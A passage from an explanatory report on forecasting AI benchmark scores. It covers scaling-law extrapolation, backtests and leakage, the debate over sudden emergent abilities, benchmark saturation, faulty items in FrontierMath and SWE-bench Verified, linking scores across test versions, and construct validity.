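If the oldest model gets one more answer right by luck, the forecast falls from 41% to 13%. One more right answer has little effect on the forecast when scores are near 50%. This comparison is a little unfair because chance moves scores near 50% by more items. The standard error is about 1 item at a score of 1% and 5 items at 50%. But even if the newest model in the second group got 55 items right instead of 50, the wait for 90% would only fall to 2.6 years. The line depends on log-odds, where the standard error is about 1.0 at a score of 1% and only 0.2 at 50%.

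The errors in the date are also lopsided. In the first group, one extra item moves the date 1.3 years earlier or 7.8 years later, because a nearly flat line takes a very long time to reach 90%. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were similarly lopsided, with more uncertainty about delays than about early arrivals.

New benchmarks are the hardest to forecast by curve-fitting, but forecasting organisers like them best. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most of the results lie on the flat part of the curve.

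### Backtests and leakage

A backtest of a forecasting method fits a curve to the results of earlier models, then compares its forecasts with the actual scores of later models that were withheld from the fit. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted the curve to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

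They measured the errors by root mean square error (RMSE), which means squaring each miss, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This makes large misses count for more than in a simple average. For example, misses of 2 and 10 points average 6, but their RMSE is 7.2.

A fair backtest uses only information that a forecaster could have known at the time. Using later information is called leakage, and it makes the method look better than it is. Some leakage is easy to prevent. One of Pimpale and colleagues' predictors was a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks. For each test, they recalculated the weights using only the models available at the time of the forecast, and left out the benchmark they were predicting.

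Hindsight is harder to avoid in choosing the benchmarks. Their six came from a 2024 leaderboard that had moved to harder tests. A forecaster two years earlier would have had to choose among the tests available then, including some on which scores soon neared the maximum and some that everyone abandoned. A backtest that uses only benchmarks still in use in 2024 omits those cases.

Choosing a method can also leak knowledge of the results into a backtest. Suppose six methods each have a true error of 10 points, but their backtest errors vary by about 2 points by chance. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the six will on average appear to have an error of about 7.5 points, and anyone who reports only that one will be too confident. The S-shape also partly reflects hindsight, because researchers adopted it after seeing that many benchmarks had followed it. The surest protection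 is to record the forecast before the results exist.

### Forecasts from training compute

David Owen's study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) is an early systematic test of how well compute predicts benchmark scores. Owen fitted curves to the results of public models from different developers on BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks. Developers often train small models on far more data than is efficient because small models are cheap to run, so he adjusted each model's compute to the minimum needed to train an equally good one. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen found that compute predicts the average score over many tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. One likely reason is that some tasks improve sooner than expected and others later, so the errors partly cancel in the average.

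A developer can do better, because it knows its own compute and can train small models in the same way as the large one. The best-known case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's loss (its prediction error) from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then predicted GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered these predictions before training finished, using only information from before training began.

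The formula for HumanEval was a power law, in which *C* is compute and the average runs over a set of problems:

$$-\text{average of }\ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

For example, if *k* is 0.30, each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side of the formula. The pass rate on a single problem that a small model solves 1% of the time would then rise to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases. The formula describes steady progress, but someone watching only the pass rate would see almost nothing and then a rapid climb.

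OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is impressive for an extrapolation over a thousandfold increase in compute, but it covered less than people sometimes suppose:

- OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method needs a pass rate for the small models, and one can't measure it on a problem they never solve. These are the problems on which a new ability would show up.
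- The predicted quantity was an average of logarithms, which isn't the usual score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%.
- The prediction was about one model whose compute OpenAI knew. It gave no date, and it didn't cover other developers' models.
- Other abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

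*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) better shows how far such a law can extrapolate. The study predicted the pass rate of Pythia-12B, a public model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, from models in the same family trained with less compute, and repeated the test with progressively lower limits on that compute. On the benchmark it tested, the forecasts were useful as long as some of these models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Below that, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. OpenAI successfully extrapolated across a factor of a thousand in compute, but it had designed its training methods to behave predictably at different sizes and had removed the problems that were hardest to extrapolate.

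### Forecasts from other benchmarks

Compute is a poor way to compare models from different developers, because some developers get a much better model from the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto avoided this problem in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) by predicting hard benchmarks from easier ones. They collected scores for 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests, including MMLU and HumanEval. They reduced each model's scores to three numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Then they fitted an S-curve to predict a model's score on the target benchmark from those three numbers.

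Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and predicted 30 stronger ones, using the compute of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, as the cutoff. Several of the targets were BIG-bench tasks on which earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps. On the arithmetic tasks this cutoff made the test too easy because many of the weaker models already had near-perfect scores, so they lowered it to a quarter of its original value and removed a mathematics test from the predictors. The three numbers gave lower overall errors than compute or model size in seven of eight variations on these BIG-bench backtests. The method also did well on two benchmarks of AI agents, but those backtests held out only the top tenth of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the evidence there comes from only a few results.

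Ruan and colleagues chose three numbers instead of two or four partly because three gave the best results in most of their experiments, so their choice of method benefited slightly from hindsight. But they published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than the models used to fit the curves. The forecasts for the BIG-bench tasks held up. Those for mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were "a bit off" but followed the general trend, and were still more accurate than forecasts based on compute.

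These results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern models from before developers trained systems to reason at length. The method also requires the new model's scores on the standard tests, so it can estimate how well a model with a certain MMLU score would do as an agent, but not when such a model will arrive.

### Six methods compared, and a forecast for 2026

To get forecasts with dates, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from a known quantity. Two methods predicted the score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. This measure was either the first principal component of the other benchmarks or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. The table gives the backtest errors for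 record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute whenever there was an intermediate step. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted all the models instead of only the record-setters, release date was the worst predictor they tried. Developers release weak models alongside strong ones, so the date predicts little about a particular model. It is a better guide to the best model, which benefits from both growing compute and better methods. The differences between 8.2, 9.5 and 10.5 may well be chance, as very few models set records.

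For their real forecasts, they predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from dates, then benchmark scores from those ratings, because nearly all leading models had ratings. In February 2025 they forecast January 2026 scores on three benchmarks that were also in AI Digest's survey, which had closed a month earlier. They made separate forecasts for models in a simple harness and in the best harnesses anyone had built. The gap between the two was already large. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

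| | Curve, simple harness | Curve, best harness | Survey median | Recorded at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The recorded results were the best any system had achieved, so the best-harness forecasts are the right comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 6.1 points too high, though another passage of the paper gives the forecast as 85%, which would make the miss 4.1 points. The forecast was good, since repeating the 62.2% would have missed by 18.7 points.

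The Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, well above the typical error in the backtest. On RE-Bench, the curve predicted 0.73, while the respondents predicted the result almost exactly. The comparison puts the curve at a disadvantage because its RE-Bench data came from runs in which METR had made little effort to elicit the models' best performance. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this forecast might be too conservative.

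They had also warned that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, might have started a new trend that their data hardly covered. If so, all three forecasts should have been too low, but the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The backtest couldn't have settled this in advance, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and the forecasts reached almost a year ahead.

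The same curves gave a central estimate of December 2026 for a RE-Bench score of 1, the level of the expert reference solutions, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 by the end of 2025, about a year before the central estimate but inside the interval. An interval of nearly eight years accurately reflects how little could be concluded from the data, but it also means that almost any outcome would have counted as a success. Later work has looked for a better intermediate step than the Chatbot Arena rating. For example, Ho and colleagues extrapolate the general scale on which Epoch AI bases the ECI.

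### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All of these methods assume that the score follows a smooth curve whose beginning is visible in weaker models. The 2022 BIG-bench paper reported that scores on some tasks stayed flat as models grew and then jumped. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

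Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump even when the chance of correct reasoning rises smoothly. Suppose an arithmetic answer has ten digits and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 11% of answers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 99% it gets 90%.

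Someone forecasting the score still faces the jump, because the resolution rule counts whole answers. But this explanation suggests a better method, which is to forecast the smooth quantity and then convert it into the score. OpenAI did something similar when it used logarithms on HumanEval. Ruan and colleagues add that early studies had very few models. With five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve looks like a step. Their larger collection of models showed S-curves on the same tasks, and they could often predict the climb from models that did only slightly better than guessing.

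Critics have answered that some jumps survive a change of metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, points to modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and two translation tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that smooth metrics can also mislead. On a multiple-choice test, a model may give the correct option a higher probability without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. The Brier score, added up over the options, has a similar problem. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each averages 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model appears to have improved on the first, although both give the same probabilities whatever the question.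 The paper finds that abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, even on continuous metrics.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) also focuses on the incorrect answer options. The researchers tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how each model's raw probabilities are converted into accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

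Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends partly on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model puts 40% on the correct answer to a question with four options. It answers correctly if it puts 20% on each of the others, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. A forecaster who predicted the 40% perfectly still wouldn't know whether the model would answer correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, but they aren't sure this will work, because the probability of a wrong option can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one.

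The dispute has narrowed since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the internal workings of models during a single training run. Forecasters can therefore use continuous metrics to anticipate some jumps in a score, but the score may still rise even if those metrics are flat.

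## Saturation, faulty items and changes of version

The S-curves that forecasters fit to benchmark scores are flat at both ends. Near the bottom, one lucky answer can shift a forecast by years. Near the top, a system can improve a great deal while its score hardly changes, so the score can no longer be used to tell whose forecast of its ability was closer. Faulty items can make scores level off in this way well below 100%. If the maintainers repair the test before a forecast's target date, someone has to decide how to use a result on the new version to judge a prediction about the old one.

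### How far a gain in ability moves the score

If the score follows the logistic curve and ability is measured in log-odds, a one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 wherever the system starts, but the effect on the score depends heavily on the starting point.

| Score before | Score after | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
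| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The same gain is worth 23.1 points at 50% and 3.1 points at 95%. Chance also moves the score less near the ceiling, but this doesn't fully compensate. With *n* items and a score of *s*, the standard error of the log-odds is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,s(1-s)}}$$

A test needs about 5 times as many items to measure ability as precisely at a score of 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. A score of 100% puts no upper limit on ability, and a score of 0% puts no lower limit.

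Faulty items lower the score at which the curve levels off. If 6 items in 100 are impossible, a system that scores 93% is solving 98.9% of the sound ones. Another unit of ability would raise its score to only 93.6%. Someone who didn't know about the faulty items would think that seven points of progress remained instead of one.

### When the result is only "at least this good"

Statisticians call an outcome censored if they know only that it lies beyond some point. A score near the ceiling is a censored measurement of ability, because the system is at least that good and may be much better. The usual scoring rules still apply to a forecast of the score itself, even if the result is 98%. If the forecast was about ability, the organisers can set a cap in advance, say 90%, and count any higher score as "at least 90%".

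Results below the cap get the ordinary penalty. For results at or above a cap *c*, the two penalties become

$$\text{Log score} = -\ln\Pr(Y \ge c) \qquad \text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{c} F(x)^2\,dx$$

If scores are capped at 90%, a forecaster who gave a 70% chance to scores of 90% or more gets a log penalty of 0.36, and one who gave it 20% gets 1.61. The penalty doesn't depend on how they divided that probability between 91% and 99%. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds below the cap. Forecasters still do best by reporting their honest probabilities up to the cap, but they have no reason to think carefully about what lies above it.

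Treating saturated scores as lower bounds works only if scores below saturation count as exact. Epoch AI thinks untested models might have beaten the RE-Bench result of 1.13, so one could call that a lower bound too. Suppose two forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.3, one centred on 1.1 and the other on 1.4. If 1.13 is exact, their log penalties are −0.28 and 0.12, so the first forecast is better. (A log penalty can be negative because a density can exceed 1.) If 1.13 is only a lower bound, the penalties are 0.78 and 0.20, so the second is better. But some model always remains untested, so by this reasoning every result would be a lower bound and no forecast would ever be penalised for being too high. It was better to ask for the best measured score, as the survey did.

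Forecasts of dates are easier to grade early. Suppose reviewers decide in January to grade a set of them on 1 September. If a record has passed its threshold by then, they know the exact date and use the ordinary score. If it hasn't, they use −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to a date after 1 September. Forecasters who expected the record to pass the threshold in June then get a worse score, so an early review can penalise forecasts that were too early as well as those that were too cautious. The method doesn't work for a forecast of the December score.

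### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks. They started from 190 that appeared in 61 reports by major developers, kept those in regular use with good leaderboard data, and added others to cover a wider range of designs. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level that seems attainable. They call it stagnant if the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not approaching that level. The distinction matters to forecasters because scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again when a new kind of model arrives.

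Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}} \qquad S = e^{-R^2} \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

*S* is close to 1 when the differences between the five scores are within the noise and close to 0 when the scores clearly differ. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an *S* of at least 0.7, which the study calls high or very high saturation, and 14 of those had an *S* of at least 0.9.

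The ordinary formula for the standard error uses *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues used its square root to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. For a test with 500 items and top five scores running from 81% down to 76%, the square root gives the same result as if the test had about 22 items, and the index is 0.85 (high). With the ordinary formula, the index is 0.02 (low). When the researchers applied the ordinary formula to their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The claim that about half of benchmarks have saturated therefore depends heavily on whether the formula uses *n* or its square root.

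The index also leaves out half of the definition, since it doesn't measure whether the scores are near a ceiling. A benchmark on which five models all score between 1% and 2% would get a high value. The 29 may therefore include some stagnant benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges.

Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap between scores more weight when *n* is larger. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Those with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

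The study also found no benefit from keeping the test items private, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Privacy doesn't prevent saturation, though, since a system that can solve the problems without having seen them will still reach the ceiling.

Once a benchmark saturates, new results may stop appearing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and several other leading models. It adds that developers may leave out a test for other reasons, such as cost. A forecast tied to such a test could resolve on an old record because nobody had tested the newer models.

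Researchers have tried to learn more from saturated tests by looking at how models solve the items. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions to easy problems. The researchers used its verdicts to predict how able each of 16 newer models would be on harder problems. The average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of that of a simple baseline. But the baseline assumed no progress, since it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. In mathematics and science, the judge-based predictions still failed to beat it in four of ten periods. They also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. The method is therefore a poor way to settle forecasts, because forecasters disagree most when a new kind of model appears.

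### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI. Fourteen months later the record was 97.6%. Two problems have always been public and don't count towards the score.

| System | Version | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (July 2025) | original | about 5% | 2 or 3 |
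| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026) | original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Even the scores on the original version aren't strictly comparable. GPT-5 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that testers ran both by hand in web apps with web search. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that they also tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand, through the ChatGPT website. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025 and repairs to two problems in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro failed three problems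 because of connection errors and might otherwise have scored as much as 25%.

OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI doesn't consider the difference statistically significant, but one would expect the opposite pattern if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see.

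The largest break came with the corrections. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that models rank similarly on the two versions but score higher on the new one.

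Part of the rise from 38% to 88% came from repairing the test. If models always failed the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems and the two public problems were sound, the highest possible score on the original version was 29 out of 48, or 60%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 successes were 62% of the 29 sound problems. On those assumptions, the corrections account for about 24 of the 50 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high, because models may already have received credit for some of the problems Epoch AI later corrected.

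The corrections also affect how accurate the forecasts look. The Manifold traders' median of 60% to 70% seems far too low next to 97.6%, but it might have been close to the highest possible score on the original version. Some traders may have expected a correction, however. The 2025 survey's median forecast of 40% and the result of 40.7% were both for the first three tiers, where Epoch AI later corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems. If all 128 had been unsolvable, the system that scored 40.7% would have solved about 71% of the sound ones. The median forecast was almost exactly right about the score, but anyone who took 40% to mean that AI could solve two-fifths of such problems may have been much too pessimistic.

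Scores on the corrected version soon approached the maximum. In June, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra then solved 40 of the 41 private problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

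If we treat the 41 problems as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, a score of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 89% to 99.9% (a 90% interval). The odds of success are then between 8 to 1 and 800 to 1. A later model that scored 41 could be far better than Astra or no better.

A harder test from the same organisation has the opposite problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked AI systems to prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Its score is near the maximum on the other benchmark and near zero on this one, so a moderate improvement in Astra would not change either score much.

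### Were the SWE-bench forecasters wrong?

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. Two months later, OpenAI published an audit that might change how one judges the miss. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

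In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 7 had other faults.

The figure of 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found difficult, so one can't extend it to all 500. If the 82 flawed problems are impossible and the other 418 are sound, the highest possible score is

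$$\frac{500-82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

No system could then have reached the forecast of 88%, and the record of 80.9% would mean that the best system had solved about 97% of the valid problems.

But 83.6% can't be a hard ceiling. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems, or about 435, had each been solved by at least one model, so models must have solved at least 17 of the flawed ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If those are among the 82, only 51 flawed problems remain unsolved, about 10% of the benchmark, which is the top of Epoch AI's earlier 5 to 10% estimate of the error rate. The two estimates may therefore disagree less than they seem to, with OpenAI counting every unfair problem and the earlier analyses mostly counting those that were impossible to solve. A system that solved all the sound problems and the same 31 unfair ones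 would score 89.8%, so a score of 88% was possible.

A model may solve an unfair problem because of what it saw in training rather than through skill. One of the 31 problems required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail it had apparently learned from the release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers over 15 turns, looking for signs that they had been trained on the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the tasks. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

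Contamination inflates the record score, while faulty tests lower it. If the record-holding system solved 31 unfair problems from memory, it solved about 89% of the sound ones, compared with 97% if it solved none of the unfair ones. Both figures are above the forecast of 88%, but neither is a clean measure of programming ability, because memory may have helped with sound problems too.

The forecasters were wrong about the score by 7.1 points, and the audit doesn't change that. Anyone who forecasts a benchmark score is also forecasting how many of its items are faulty, and some respondents explicitly expected scores to level off near 90%. But the error gives little reason to think the forecasters were too optimistic about what AI could do. Epoch AI also thought that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of the error, and the audit makes faulty items a more plausible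 explanation than they seemed at the time.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited the test for similar flaws.

### Linking one version to another

When a new version replaces an old one, a forecast made on the old scale needs a conversion. Placing the scores of two benchmarks, or two versions of one, on a common scale is called linking. The simplest way is to run the same systems on both and fit a straight line:

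$$g(\text{new}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(\text{old}) + \epsilon$$

The function *g* is the chosen scale, such as log-odds, and ε is noise. If β is 1, the new version is harder or easier by a constant amount, and a trend has the same slope on both versions. If β is anything else, progress looks faster or slower on the new version even when the systems are the same. Similar rankings on the two versions, like those Epoch AI reported for FrontierMath, don't show that β is 1, because β could be 0.5 or 2 without changing the order.

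Costa tested two such links in his audit of the public record. The first was between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon. Seven systems had results on both, and on a logarithmic scale the slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

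That difference builds up over several doublings. Suppose a forecaster predicted that the time horizon would double four times, to 16 times its starting value, and on version 1.0 it did. With a slope of 1.206, the same progress would appear as 28-fold growth on version 1.1, though the interval allows anything from 17-fold to 47-fold. Someone who checked the unconverted forecast against version 1.1 would conclude that progress had been much faster than predicted.

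The other link was between MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, for six systems. Here the slope depended on the scale.

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.976 |
| Probit (similar to log-odds, but based on the normal curve) | 1.043 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

The S-curve helps explain how the same six systems can give such different slopes. Suppose a new test is harder by exactly one unit of log-odds. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on the old test would go from about 60% to 77% on the new one. The two gains are equal in log-odds, but the second is 1.7 times as large in percentage points. Anyone converting an MMLU forecast therefore has to choose a scale, and the data don't determine which one is right. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more answer options and a greater emphasis on reasoning, so even if scores on the two tests fell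 on a perfect line, that wouldn't prove they measure the same ability.

Six or seven systems are too few to establish a link. Costa calculates that with that many, one can reliably detect a slope different from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. For MMLU in log-odds, the chance of detecting a departure as small as the observed one was 6%, barely above the 5% rate of false alarms. The slope of 0.976, with an interval from 0.793 to 1.159, therefore doesn't show that the two tests differ by a constant amount. Detecting a departure of 10% would require about 23 systems tested on both versions for the MMLU pair and 31 for METR's, assuming the same noise and a similar spread of scores. Including very weak and very strong systems could reduce those numbers, so maintainers who plan a revision would benefit from keeping a varied set of older models to run on both versions.

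Compute estimates and METR time horizons also have little overlap, with only seven of the audit's 62 systems having both. The 35 systems with downloadable weights all have a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, but most lack a compute estimate. A curve relating compute to time horizon would rest on seven systems that aren't a random sample.

Most of the measurements also come from METR's time-horizon programme. It produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73.2%) that Costa counted in his record, excluding plain release announcements. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources. METR's results share tasks and methods, so an error in either could affect all 52. If a forecaster fits a trend to METR's past results and checks it against METR's next one, the same error could affect both the forecast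 and the check, and so go unnoticed.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the 62 systems partly because they were useful for studying how capability depends on compute. The 73.2% therefore describes his selection, and a collection built around FrontierMath or software benchmarks would have a different dominant source. His line fits also treat the old scores as exact. Random error in those scores normally biases a fitted slope towards zero, so the true slope between METR's versions may be higher than 1.206. The shortage of systems with results on both versions is easier to confirm, because anyone can check which models have them.

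## Whether the benchmark measures the capability that was forecast

The Metaculus crowd's 2020 forecast for SuperGLUE missed by only a tenth of a point. The benchmark's designers had presented it as a general test of language understanding. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". But SuperGLUE had only eight tasks, all in written English: four on answering questions, two on whether one statement follows from another, one on word senses, and one on which words refer to the same thing. Even an almost exact forecast of the score was therefore very little evidence that computers would soon understand language.

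Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made this objection to SuperGLUE, its predecessor GLUE, and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. GLUE's designers chose its tasks from 30 suggestions by colleagues, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. No theory of language guided the choice, and the tasks barely covered negation or the way context changes meaning. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks, but object to treating a score on a few tasks as a measure of a general ability.

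### Kinds of validity

Whether a benchmark score measures the ability that was forecast is a question of construct validity. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed this idea in 1955 for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. Samuel Messick later treated the different kinds of evidence for validity as parts of one judgement about what a score means. On this view, how well a score supports a claim depends on the claim. For example, a high score on SWE-bench Verified is good evidence that a system can make a failing test pass, but much weaker evidence that it can do a software engineer's job.

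A benchmark has content validity if its items cover the whole ability it is meant to measure. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. If someone forecasts that AI will be able to do most paid work, a typical set of benchmarks will leave out most of that work.

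Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree about which systems are better. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings on the 48 that were neither saturated nor affected by formatting problems. Reasoning benchmarks tended to rank the models similarly, but social bias benchmarks often didn't, and some pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A forecast that AI would become less biased could therefore come true on one benchmark and fail on another. Desai and colleagues caution that bias may have several distinct parts, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad.

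Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less than tests of the same ability. Desai and colleagues checked this by taking pairs of benchmarks and predicting which withheld answers were correct, first with one ability estimate per model and then with a separate estimate for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate estimates raised the AUC by only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. These benchmarks are therefore of little use for testing a forecast that reasoning will improve while knowledge stays the same. The AUC rose by 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, which indicates that those two abilities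 are distinct.

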